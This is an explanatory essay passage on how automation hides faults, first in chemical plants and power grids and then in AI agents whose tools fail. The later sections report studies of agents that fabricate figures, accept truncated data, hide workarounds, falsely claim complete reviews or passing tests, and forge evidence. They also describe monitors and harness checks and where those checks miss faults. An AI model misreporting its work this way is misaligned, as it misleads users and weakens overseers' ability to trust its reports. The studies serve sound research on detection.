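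*MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) takes a more active approach, adding a small, irregular up-and-down signal to the target for the gas that a simulated plant vents. The researchers left the controllers on because the plant is unstable without them, and they avoided disturbing the temperatures because the reaction could run away. To compare how the plant responds at different frequencies, they recorded the reactor pressure, the position of the reactor's cooling valve and the composition of one product, with ten runs each for normal operation and two disturbances. A controller can hold a variable near its target even when the relationship between the plant's inputs and outputs has changed substantially, and the added signal can reveal that change.

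One of the two disturbances was fault 4, in which the reactor's cooling water is warmer, rather than the condenser's. The cooling loop compensates by moving the valve, and the plant's underlying behaviour does not change. The researchers included it to check that their method could tell a disturbance like this from a structural change. This is an important limitation for detecting masking, because a plant may respond to a nudge in the same way even when most of its cooling margin is gone. The test therefore cannot replace a reading of the valve.

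Even that reading can be wrong. In faults 14 and 15 of the benchmark, a cooling valve sticks, so its true position differs from the controller's command. A monitor that reads only the command would then give the wrong margin, much as a faulty spoiler signal probably delayed the safeguard on the Sriwijaya 737.

Hand-flying might help a pilot stay aware, but operators cannot run this plant with the controllers off because it is unstable. Of the two remedies in dispute between Norman and the critics of automation, they can therefore use only better information about the correction.

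### How much power a line can carry

A power grid can get much closer to failure than fault 5 does while its voltage remains normal. A simple grid with one power source, one line and one load shows why. Let E be the voltage at the source, V the voltage at the load and P the power the load draws. The line has a reactance X, the opposition its magnetic field creates to alternating current. The load has a unity power factor, meaning its current rises and falls in step with its voltage, as in an electric heater.

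The current is P/V, so the voltage across the line is XP/V. This voltage is a quarter of a cycle out of step with V, so the two combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

E² = V² + (XP/V)²

Solving for the power gives:

P = V√(E² − V²) / X

The power is zero when V equals E, because no current flows, and zero again when V is zero. It peaks in between. V² and E² − V² always add up to E², so their product is largest when they are equal. That happens at V² = E²/2:

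V = 0.71E and P = E²/2X

No load can draw more than this through the line. Drawing more current delivers more power while the voltage is above 0.71E, but below that, the extra current lowers the voltage so much that the power falls. Any smaller amount of power can therefore flow at two voltages, and grids normally run at the higher one. Engineers call the graph of voltage against power a nose curve because of its shape, and the maximum power is at the tip.

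Without voltage support, an operator would see the voltage sag as the load approached the maximum. At 80 per cent of the maximum load, V is 0.89E, low enough to attract attention.

### What capacitors do to the warning

Grid operators do not let the voltage sag that far. They connect capacitors near the load, which supply reactive power, the power that flows back and forth in each cycle without doing any work. The line's magnetic field needs reactive power, and a shortage of it pulls the voltage down. A capacitor's susceptance B measures how much current it draws for a given voltage. That current is a quarter of a cycle ahead of the voltage, and as it flows through the line it raises the load voltage. The equation becomes:

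E² = V²(1 − BX)² + (XP/V)²

The same argument as before puts the maximum at (1 − BX)V = 0.71E, so:

V = 0.71E / (1 − BX) and P = E² / 2X(1 − BX)

If BX is 0.3, the line can deliver 43 per cent more power, but the limit, at the tip of the nose, now comes at 1.01E, slightly above the source's own voltage. Van Cutsem notes in *Voltage Instability* (2000) that heavy use of such capacitors in real grids allows larger power transfers but brings the point of instability closer to normal voltage.

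In the table, automation connects just enough capacitors to hold V at E as the load grows. Loads are in multiples of E²/X, so the line's limit without capacitors is 0.5.

| Load | Voltage without capacitors | BX needed to hold V at E | Voltage at the limit | Maximum load with those capacitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95E | 0.05 | 0.74E | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.71E | 0.13 | 0.82E | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | cannot supply the load | 0.20 | 0.88E | 0.63 |
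| 0.7 | cannot supply the load | 0.29 | 0.99E | 0.70 |

The operator sees the same voltage, E, in every row, even though the load in the last row is within a tenth of a per cent of the maximum. The correction here also moves the point of failure towards the normal reading, whereas in the general worked example of a control loop it hid the fault without moving the limit. If the load grew much beyond 0.7, the automation could hold V at E only on the wrong side of the nose, where connecting another capacitor lowers the voltage.

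Van Cutsem considers a large disturbance that suddenly reduces what the grid can deliver, such as the loss of a line or a generator, a more realistic trigger than steady growth in demand. Suppose the line in the first row of the table consists of two parallel circuits and one of them trips. X doubles, so the same load is now 0.6 on the new scale, and the capacitors already connected allow a maximum of only 0.55. Before the trip, the voltage was perfect and the line was carrying 57 per cent of its maximum. Afterwards, it cannot supply the load unless the automation quickly adds almost as much capacitance as is already connected.

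### Tap changers and generator limits

When the voltage on a power grid falls, many appliances draw less power, which would normally ease the load on the grid. A simple heater at 90 per cent of its normal voltage draws only 81 per cent of its normal power. But other automatic devices undo this reduction.

Transformers between the transmission grid and local networks have tap changers, which adjust the winding ratio in small steps to keep the local voltage within a narrow band. When the transmission voltage drops, the tap changer restores the customers' voltage, and their demand recovers too. *電圧安定性に関する解析例*, a set of worked examples on voltage stability from the Institute of Electrical Engineers of Japan, explains that the load on the transmission grid therefore behaves as a constant-power load, even if the appliances themselves would have drawn less at the lower voltage.

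On the lower side of the nose curve, each tap changer step meant to raise the local voltage lowers it instead. The controller still measures a low voltage, so it keeps stepping until it runs out of taps. Each step also lowers the transmission voltage further.

Thermostats add to the problem more slowly. After a voltage drop, electric heaters give less heat, so their thermostats keep them on longer. Across thousands of homes, demand recovers over several minutes. If the drop is large enough, the heaters stay on all the time and the thermostats cannot compensate any further. Electric motors return to drawing most of their earlier power within about a second, which matters on hot days, when many of them drive air conditioners.

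Generators are the other main support for voltage. A regulator adjusts the current in the generator's rotor to hold the voltage steady, and a limiter stops that current from overheating the rotor. The limiter allows small overloads for longer than large ones, so a generator can temporarily hold the voltage steady with more rotor current than it can sustain.

Van Cutsem simulates how these devices act together. A load gets most of its power from a remote system over a long line and the rest from a nearby generator. About ten seconds after one circuit of the line trips, the generator's rotor current is already above its long-term limit, even though the transmission voltage has settled at roughly 96 per cent of nominal and the system appears to have recovered.

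After 20 seconds the tap changer starts to restore the local voltage, taking one step every ten seconds. Each step raises the local voltage but also makes the generator supply more reactive power. Then the limiter acts and the generator stops holding its voltage. Further steps have almost no effect at first and later lower the local voltage. The transmission voltage drops to 75 per cent and stops falling only because the tap changer has reached its last tap. In a second version, with the nearby generator producing more power, the generator loses synchronism with the rest of the grid, probably causing a local blackout.

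This resembles the Sriwijaya accident, where the autothrottle's correction created a disturbance that the autopilot had to counter. Each device works as designed, but the tap changer hides the problem from customers by passing it to the generator, which hides it from the grid until its limiter acts.

Venkatasubramanian and Li analysed the blackout of 2 July 1996 in the western United States by tuning computer models to match measurements from the grid. They trace it to a shortage of reactive power in the Idaho area, and conclude that the same limit, on generators' rotor current, probably played a crucial part in turning the instability into a fast collapse.

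### Tokyo, 23 July 1987

The best-known case of voltage collapse under rising demand happened in Tokyo on 23 July 1987, a very hot day. *Great Advances in Power System Stabilizing Technology triggered by the Wide-area Outage* (Egawa, 2009) describes how demand rose abnormally fast when people went back to work after lunch. The voltage collapsed on the Tokyo Electric Power Company's main network and caused the largest wide-area blackout in the region around the capital. In the research that followed, engineers found for the first time that a real grid, like a textbook one, could have more than one voltage for the same flow of power.

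The Institute of Electrical Engineers of Japan later simulated this kind of afternoon in *個別VQC方式を用いた電圧安定性解析例*. The example uses a model grid with ten generators, in which demand grows by 400 megawatts a minute after a weekday lunch break. The controller at each substation adds up how far the voltage has strayed outside a narrow band and for how long, much as the integral term in an ordinary controller adds up error. When the total passes a set value, the controller switches capacitors or changes a tap.

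At first the controllers keep correcting the voltage, which stays near the lower limit of the permitted band. Later the shortage of reactive power grows and the voltage starts to fall noticeably. Each switching of a capacitor or tap also changes the voltage more than before, and then the voltage collapses.

In the last state that the simulation could solve before the collapse, the main substations in the area with most of the demand were at 497 to 503 kilovolts, close to the network's nominal 500. But more than 99 per cent of the capacitor capacity was in use, and one generator had reached its reactive-power limit, though most of the others still had some reserve.

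The masking was incomplete, because an operator who compared the readings with the controllers' target of 525 kilovolts for these substations would have seen a shortfall of about 5 per cent. But a reading of 500 kilovolts on a 500-kilovolt network does not suggest that the grid is about to fail, whereas a display of unused capacitors would have shown that almost none were left.

The growing swings are a second possible warning. Near the tip of the nose, a small correction has a large effect on voltage, so operators could measure the approaching limit from the grid's response to routine switching. A precise alarm may be hard to build this way. Van Beers and colleagues looked for a related sign in damaged drones and point out that the controller's constant influence makes it difficult to identify the exact moment of instability from such signs alone.

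### Monitoring the reserve

Operators of chemical plants and power grids need to monitor the controlled variable, how much the automation is correcting it, and how much more correction is available. Effort-based alerts on some aircraft similarly monitor the correction. In a plant, this means comparing how far open each valve is with what the weather and production rate should require. In a grid, it means tracking how much more reactive power the generators and capacitors could supply.

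Tokyo's current grid operator, TEPCO Power Grid, now lists securing voltage stability and keeping voltage at its proper level as separate aims in its operating rules. The distinction is easy to miss because, on most days, a grid with proper voltage levels also has stable voltage.

Some of the reserve is less useful than it looks, so the total can be misleading. A capacitor's output falls with the square of the voltage, so at 90 per cent voltage it supplies only 81 per cent of its normal reactive power, just when the grid needs more. A generator can maintain its output as the voltage falls, until it reaches its limit. Huang and Zhang simulated a small grid with motors, tap changers and switched capacitors, and stress the importance of reserves that can respond dynamically, as generators do. Location also matters, because reactive power is hard to transmit over long lines. In the Tokyo-style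 simulation, the grid collapsed even though most of the generators had reserve left.

The reserve also has to suit the direction in which the voltage is moving. Investigators named voltage as the primary factor in the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, according to a November 2025 paper by Japan's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy on how voltage affects stable grid operation. The voltage rose too high, so the grid needed equipment that could absorb reactive power. Spare capacitors, which supply it, would not have helped.

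Operators also need to compare the reserve with what may happen next, as Woods argued for adaptive systems in general. For example, the two-circuit line could survive the trip only if it already had enough capacitors in reserve. An operator can calculate that amount in advance, while the voltage is still normal.

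## Experiments on AI agents whose tools fail

The position of a control wheel or cooling valve can show how hard an automatic system is working. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is the log of its tool calls and their results, but the person who set the task often reads only the final answer. In 2026, several research groups deliberately broke agents' tools to see what the agents would do and what they would tell the user.

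### How agents call tools and how researchers break them

A language model produces only text, so it cannot open a file or query a database by itself. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model writes a request that names a tool and its inputs. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then receives the whole conversation again and writes either another request or its answer. A failed call therefore reaches the model only as more text, such as an error code. If a tool returns a wrong number in the usual format, nothing marks it as wrong.

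Researchers usually inject faults with code that sits between the agent and its tools and interferes with a chosen call. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford did this in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), using 30 tasks that involved real files, databases and a local web server. An agent worked normally until it made a particular call, which then failed in some way, such as timing out, being denied permission or returning only part of the data. Some faults had an even chance of clearing when the agent tried again, while others lasted for the whole run. The researchers knew the correct answer to every task and had built in another way to reach it without the broken call.

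### Three behaviours with one name

Researchers use "silent failure" for at least three different behaviours. Suppose an agent has to add up a year's sales, and the database returns only the first six months.

- **Undisclosed workaround:** the agent notices the gap, finds the other six months in a backup, gives the right total and does not mention the problem.
- **Accepted bad data:** the agent never notices and presents the half-year total as the total for the year.
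- **Invented result:** the agent makes up a plausible figure for the year.

"Notices" here means only that the agent's text or later actions reflect the fault.

Only the undisclosed workaround compensates for a fault as the autopilot does. The autopilot holds the wings level, and this agent delivers the right total. But the agent has also used up a margin that the user doesn't know about, and the next task will fail if the backup is missing too. An agent that accepts bad data does nothing to counter the fault. The 737's thrust-split monitor probably failed this way, by relying on a spoiler reading that was believable but too low. An invented result is more like a broken attitude display that shows level wings while the aircraft rolls.

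Comparing the agent's total with the true one would expose accepted bad data and most invented results. A workaround still produces the right total, so someone would have to look at the log to find it.

### Data accepted on first contact

Kaynar and colleagues tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faults and sorted the outcomes into three groups. In one group, called honest failure, the agent reported the data as unavailable or gave no result.

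| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 68% | 27% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 18% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33% | 48% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 55% | 26% |

"Fabricated" covers any wrong or unsupported value that the agent stated as fact, so it includes both bad data the agent accepted and results it invented. In one run, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. It had added up real numbers, but from only half of the rows, because the read was cut off.

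The rate of fabrication depended heavily on the type of fault. Fabrication occurred in 38.3 per cent of runs when a tool returned partial data, but in only 15.3 per cent when the operating system refused permission, where 78.1 per cent of runs ended in honest failure. The researchers then changed only the tool's response, keeping the tool and the moment of the fault the same. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2 per cent of runs, compared with 16.0 per cent for an explicit refusal. This is good evidence that the content of the response affects how often agents fabricate, although the difference was small for the weakest model.

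When a lasting fault produced a visible error, agents that retried the call three or more times fabricated an answer less often (7.0 per cent of runs) than those that retried at most once (20.7 per cent). When the tool returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91 per cent of runs. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts the bad data as valid at first contact and builds its answer on it.

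The number of retries is indirect evidence, because an agent could suspect a result and use it anyway. But another test supports the explanation. When the agents did not reason step by step, they were correct about as often as before, but fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent. Reasoning apparently helped them notice data that looked incomplete.

The rate for partial data is probably too low, since the fault didn't change the tool's output in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. On the other hand, all four models are weaker than the best ones now available.

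### Announced errors and believable wrong values

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) separately measured whether agents noticed faults and whether they finished their tasks. The study ran 1,920 trials on 24 tasks, such as trading shares and booking travel. The six models were a reasoning version and an ordinary version from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

In some trials a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected the name of an input, always with an error message. In others the call succeeded and the result had the right format but the wrong content. For instance, a number was 20 to 60 per cent off, or a list was missing an item.

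Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials with an error message and 58.8 per cent of trials with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8 per cent of trials where the call had worked properly. Some of the apparent detections were therefore false alarms that would have happened anyway. A rough correction is to ask how much of the remaining 73.2 per cent the fault added:

(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 0.44

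By the same calculation, agents caught announced errors 88% of the time and wrong values less than half the time.

The reasoning versions detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both recovered about equally often. Three pairs of models are too few to establish a general weakness of reasoning models, but the results suggest that more reasoning does not necessarily lead to more checking.

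Wrong values seemed to do little damage. When a tool returned one, 60.4 per cent of trials left the files, bookings and so on in the same state as a fault-free run, close to the 63.3 per cent rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other. Kraishan warns against being reassured by this, because an agent that only reads a wrong value may take all the right actions and still tell the user something false.

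Neither study can identify workarounds that the agent didn't disclose. Kraishan judged whether an agent had noticed a fault by what it wrote next, so an agent that noticed a fault and said nothing counts as not having noticed. Kaynar and colleagues count a correct answer as a recovery whether or not the agent disclosed how it reached that answer.

### Noticing a wrong value without repairing it

In an e-commerce study in *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on nine workflows from a real business. They put a wrong value into the record of a half-finished task and let the agent continue. For example, a viewer who mostly watches local football gets the interest label "blockchain" because one video mentioned blockchain-based fan tokens. Each of the 167 cases also had a version with the correct value and one with an obvious failure.

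The models completed 72 to 83 per cent of tasks when the tool returned the correct value, 51 to 56 per cent when it failed obviously, and 28 to 40 per cent when it returned a believable wrong value. An obvious failure was therefore less harmful than a believable wrong value.

The models noticed the wrong value in only 21 to 34 per cent of runs. This is much lower than Kraishan's figure, partly because the definition of noticing was stricter and required an agent to identify the anomaly and act on it. The agents here had also inherited the value from steps they had not carried out themselves.

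Noticing the problem was often not enough for an agent to complete its task. The researchers had arranged for the original tool to return the correct value if the agent called it again, yet in 58 per cent of the runs where an agent noticed the problem, the last value it had from that tool was still the wrong one. Agents that noticed and called the tool again completed 66 per cent of tasks, compared with 39 per cent for those that noticed but did not call it again. Some agents obtained the right data and then overrode it with a rule of their own, or added claims that the data did not support.

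### Silent faults in real services

Experiments with injected faults are relevant to practice because real tools also fail silently. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 scientific tools that agents can use through a platform called ToolUniverse. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. Of these, 52 arose in the API, the interface through which programs query a database, and 25 in the wrapper, the code that adapts the API for agents.

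Missing data was the most common problem. For example, an API might return the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent might then describe them as "the records". Singh and colleagues wrote test cases where the documentation already suggested a fault, so their results do not measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. They also observed, without giving a count, that agents generally disclosed visible failures, such as a refused authorisation, but often did not disclose that results might be cut off.

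In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs. Eleven accepted at least one of these requests without returning an error. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which in one case was 691 times too large.

*SilentProbe* (2026), a study of commercial services, reports that 94 of 192 runs ended with a search that returned nothing. Most answers included some caution, but in 28 per cent of the silent failures the agent told the user without qualification that nothing existed, and in 12 per cent it made up a figure. One model said that US companies employ "5 to 7 million engineers", a number that did not come from the tool. In 11 of the 94 runs the agent tried another search term, but this never helped. For example, when a search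 for "information security" failed, agents tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the service's term was "it".

### When the tool returns nothing usable

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) left no way to find the correct answer. Their questions asked for a value, such as an account balance, that existed only in a fictional company system, and the tool always failed to retrieve it. The main analysis covers 688 questions put to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

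The model never gave a dishonest answer when the tool reported an error, but 45.3 per cent of its answers were dishonest when the tool reported success and had blanked out the value. The average over all types of failure was 14.1 per cent. Dishonest answers included inventing a balance, repeating unreadable characters as if they were the balance, and blaming a company policy that did not exist.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between the zero for announced errors and the 15.3 per cent that Kaynar and colleagues found after a refusal of permission. An agent that needs a single value and has one broken tool can do little except report the failure. In a longer task with other sources, it has more chances to go wrong after seeing the error. Announcing an error makes an honest answer much more likely but does not guarantee one.

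### Do agents report their workarounds?

There is little direct evidence on undisclosed workarounds. None of the studies described here measures how often an agent finds a fault, gets around it and leaves it out of its report.

One of Kaynar and colleagues' experiments shows what such a count would involve. They normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they allowed it on tasks with a locked file, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent. The file's owner might well want to know that an agent had unlocked it, but the scoring did not record whether the agent reported doing so.

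The closest measurement is of agents that skipped work although nothing was broken. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files, each of which fitted within the amount of text the model could handle. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. The prompt asked agents to report how they had scoped the review, but in 52.8 per cent of these incomplete runs the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not mention the gap. The combined rate of false claims and omissions ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

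This shows that agents often substitute an easier method without saying so. But the substitute usually gave worse results, whereas compensation keeps results normal. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that looked at every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, so the rates may be lower in everyday work.

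They also describe a study by Guo and colleagues in which broken tools or missing files made tasks impossible, and agents concealed this and reported success without compensating for the faults. In a similar example from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception, a coding agent wrote that its implementation was incomplete because it had changed no files, and then reported "All tests passing." The example shows that an agent can notice a problem and leave it out of its report, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because the benchmark set up conditions meant to induce deception.

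Most evidence from ordinary use concerns false reports in general. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent. In a separate set of 339 such claims, 69 per cent overstated what the agent had achieved. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists 86 incidents in which a coding assistant claimed an action without evidence, and 53 in which it forged evidence such as terminal logs. These two counts are of reported incidents, so they do not give a rate.

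AI-written code can also hide faults long after the agent has finished, for instance by catching an error and continuing without reporting it. None of these studies measures how often agents write such code, but Yang and colleagues describe a similar case. An agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The code discarded every instruction because each began with a comment, and the user found out only when the same errors came back after a restart.

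Developers have begun to publish related measurements. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures on the summaries a model writes for itself so that it can continue when a conversation gets too long. During training, 2.15 per cent of one model's summaries and 0.27 per cent of another's were flagged for containing instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI said that better grading lowered the rate in later runs. These figures do not measure how often a released agent finds a successful workaround and does not report it.

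### Prompts that ask agents to report faults

General instructions do little about hidden faults. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value, fabrication fell from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent overall. With partial data it rose from 38 to 40 per cent, because the instruction did not help agents that had not noticed anything missing. When Kraishan asked two models to check every result, their detection rate for wrong values went from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent. With a similar check, three models tested by Zhang and colleagues noticed more faults and called tools again more often, but completed only slightly more tasks.

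Giving the model a specific place to report failure worked much better. When Sethi and colleagues required it to write a status line, either OK or FAILED, before every answer, dishonest answers fell from 14.1 to 0.87 per cent. The line gives the agent a fixed point at which to comment, a small step towards Norman's talkative first officer. Every tool result in their benchmark was unusable, so they could not measure how often the status line would make an agent reject good data. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined told the model what to do when a tool failed.

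The way an error is presented to the model also affects how often it succeeds. Woo and colleagues repeated the error in a new message, with advice on whether to retry, correct the call or stop. On one benchmark, this raised the success rate after reported errors by 10 to 14 percentage points. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks, which include wrong values that are not reported as errors.

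### Checks outside the model

Dip and colleagues tested what happens when an agent does receive a warning. Their agents had to count the catalogue records that met two or three conditions, while the API returned wrong counts, for example by ignoring a condition. The harness checked each count with two more queries.

Suppose the catalogue has 150 blood samples, 60 of them from women. A working API satisfies this equation:

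(blood, women) + (blood, not women) = (all blood)

60 + 90 = 150

If the API ignores the condition about women, it returns 150 for both terms on the left. Their sum is 300, so at least one count must be wrong, and the harness can detect the error without having the right answer. The table gives the results for seven openly available models.

| What the harness did | Wrong answers | Range across models |
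|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| Warned the agent and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| Withheld counts that failed the check | 1.7% | 0–4% |

The warning alone hardly helped, although the agents noticed it. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40 per cent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The agents gave the number anyway, apparently because the task asked for one. Allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" helped much more, but only in combination with the warning. A general prompt to be cautious, without the check, left 73.3 per cent of answers wrong.

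Newer models had the same weakness. Without a check, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4 per cent of faulty runs. A warning and permission to abstain reduced this to 2.3 per cent, but the related GPT-5.6 Luna was still wrong 45.1 per cent of the time. When the harness withheld the suspect count, each model was wrong in at most 1.4 per cent of runs.

Withholding usually leaves the user with no number at all, and it cut correct answers in faulty runs from 16.4 to 2.4 per cent. The check also misses faults that leave the sums consistent. On six new kinds of fault, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1 to 24.5 per cent.

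Kaynar and colleagues had a similar problem with a monitor that compared an agent's answer with its tool results. Fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent overall, but only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent with partial data. The monitor ran only after a visible error, and comparing a total with the incomplete rows it was calculated from shows no mismatch.

Dip and colleagues also tried letting the harness repair a bad count by recounting in another way, which is compensating automation in the full sense. It worked fairly well on the faults they had designed it for, with 57.3 per cent of answers correct. On the six new kinds of fault, it returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones. It marked 49 of the wrong counts as verified, so a user could not have told them from correct answers. Answering "cannot be determined" is less useful when a repair would have worked, but it leaves the fault visible.

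Checking the answer cannot catch a workaround that produces the right answer. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 50 test runs in which an agent that extracts figures from technical datasheets had the right value but had skipped a required step. Checking the value flagged none of these runs, while two simple rules based only on which tools the agent had called flagged all 50. An alert based on the autopilot's correction instead of the bank angle works on the same principle. The perfect score was partly a result of the test's design, because the researchers created the faulty runs by withholding the tools whose use the rules check. The rules would also miss an agent that used the right tools on the wrong document.

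## AI agents running for months: workarounds, fallbacks and delayed discovery

The fault-injection experiments covered one task at a time, so they cannot show how long a fault stays hidden in a system in daily use. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) followed one such system for eight weeks and recorded how long each failure went unnoticed and who discovered it.

The system is a personal assistant that Wu designed and operates. It runs on a single Mac, exchanges messages over WhatsApp and Discord, and carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as sending a digest every evening. It can call models from eight providers and switches to another when its first choice fails. By the end of the study, it had 4,286 unit tests, which check individual pieces of code, and 827 checks on the system as a whole.

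Wu counted 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which something failed while every automatic indicator looked healthy. These failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output caught about 70 per cent of them, sometimes only from an impression that a digest "looked shallow".

In the 13-hour case, the agent finished a task and noted this in a file that looked like a place for notes but controlled the assistant's behaviour. Any text in the file made the model answer messages with a fixed acknowledgement, which another component removed before sending, so the user got no replies. In the 60-day case, macOS blocked a scheduled job from writing backups to an external drive. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, and the software recorded their empty output as normal.

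### Five days on a fallback

One component needed a registry file to work properly. It searched three locations, but the file was somewhere else, so for five days it ran in a fallback mode that applied no filter. It recorded this in a log line that nobody read. The unit tests passed because their sample files were laid out on the same wrong assumption about where the registry would be.

The component was apparently the assistant's own quality inspector. Wu's later incident list in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a five-day fault of the same kind in a program that uses a language model to criticise the previous day's output. The program was reading the output of three disabled jobs, yet its daily runs logged a tick. A person traced the fault after one of the program's critiques mentioned an out-of-date warning.

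This fallback kept the program running but did not keep its results correct, so anyone who compared the critiques with the jobs actually running could have found the problem. It is therefore less like an autopilot masking a fault than like the A300's disengaged autothrottles, where the only sign was a small change that the crew overlooked.

### From an error message to a news story

The second incident began with an invalid character in text the assistant had collected from the web. A nightly job sends about 290 notes to a model in batches, stores the findings, and asks a model to look for themes across them. The invalid character cut a request short, and the server returned the error "400: Bad JSON". The logging code wrote this message to the same channel as the job's results, so the job stored it as a finding.

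In the last step, the model therefore received error messages instead of news. It wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the assistant sent this to the user as a routine digest. The most important repair was a single operator that sends log messages to a separate channel.

Wu calls such a failure "fail-plausible" because the system turns an internal error into false output that is fluent and believable. The digest arrived on time and read well, but this was not masking, because anyone who looked up the story could have found the error.

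### The limits of a single case

All of this evidence comes from one system with one human operator. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, an AI collaborator, and nobody independent repeated the classification. Claude also helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper. Wu has published the reports and the code, so others can check the counts, but the frequency of each kind of failure may not generalize well to other systems.

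The sample also excludes any fault that the tests caught immediately and any that was still hidden when the study ended. Some faults probably stay hidden for more than 60 days. In September 2026 Wu found that two jobs had, over about five months, saved 327 notes that contained nothing but a command option. The program reported success every time.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. This can be true even if the 70 per cent figure is right, because that figure covers only known failures. If a system has 100 hidden failures and 30 come to light, 21 of them because somebody read the output, then reading the output has revealed 70 per cent of the known failures but only 21 per cent of all failures.

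Wu also tried to automate the reader's job with a program. In tests, its five simple text rules caught all six examples of known kinds of false output and raised no alarm on four sound ones, but they missed all four examples of new kinds. Sixteen of the 24 incidents in the enlarged collection left nothing in the user's messages for such a program to find. The program flagged nothing in its first 12 days of live use, which Wu did not count as a success because there may have been nothing to flag. The program itself also had ten silent failures.

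An audit similarly found that the older checks would have fully prevented none of the first 15 incidents, while the checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block repeats of 13. Automatic checks are therefore good at catching repeats, but a person still has to find the first case.

### Gray failure in cloud systems

Cloud engineers called part of this problem "gray failure" before language models ran agents. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with defining it as a partial failure that some parts of a system can detect and others cannot. For example, a server may pass every health check while a faulty processor core makes its applications extremely slow.

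*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to networks of AI agents. An agent with a gray failure still replies promptly and in the right format, but its answers get worse. The researchers simulated this by replacing an agent's strong model with a weak one, and had neighbouring agents score its work. Their method kept accuracy at 83.9 per cent while some agents were degraded, compared with 80.7 per cent for the best existing method. Because the replacement was sudden, the experiment does not show how quickly the scores would reveal a slow decline.

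Gray failure differs from masking in that nothing has to compensate for the fault. The fault stays hidden because the health check only tests whether the server replies, so checking the quality of the server's work can expose it. Most of the incidents that Wu describes in detail are closer to gray failure than to masking.

### How agents decline with age

Agents that run for months depend on stored notes about earlier conversations. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable ten memory systems remained over 50 to 200 simulated sessions, in more than 400 runs. The models themselves did not change, except where the researchers replaced one.

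One system kept every conversation in full and searched them for relevant passages, but as similar facts accumulated, the search often no longer returned the right passage. With GPT-6-luna, accuracy on facts that had never changed fell by 37 percentage points between session 8 and session 50. With an older model, GPT-4o-mini, the agent rarely said it did not know and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else.

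The prompt asked only for a value, which discouraged agents from admitting they didn't know it. But the researchers also gave agents tasks that depended on a remembered fact, such as writing an email to the user's gym. Most of the failed drafts still looked complete, and only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing information.

This is mostly gradual decline behind a normal appearance, with nothing counteracting it. Two of the results were more abrupt. When a fact changed repeatedly, the search-based memory handled this until the old versions outnumbered the passages that a search returns, and then its accuracy fell. The number of passages returned is a limit much like an autopilot's control authority. The other abrupt loss came from maintenance, when the model that rewrites the memory was replaced. In the worst case, the memory kept 64 percentage points fewer of its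 stored facts than in a run without the replacement.

### Reserves that run out

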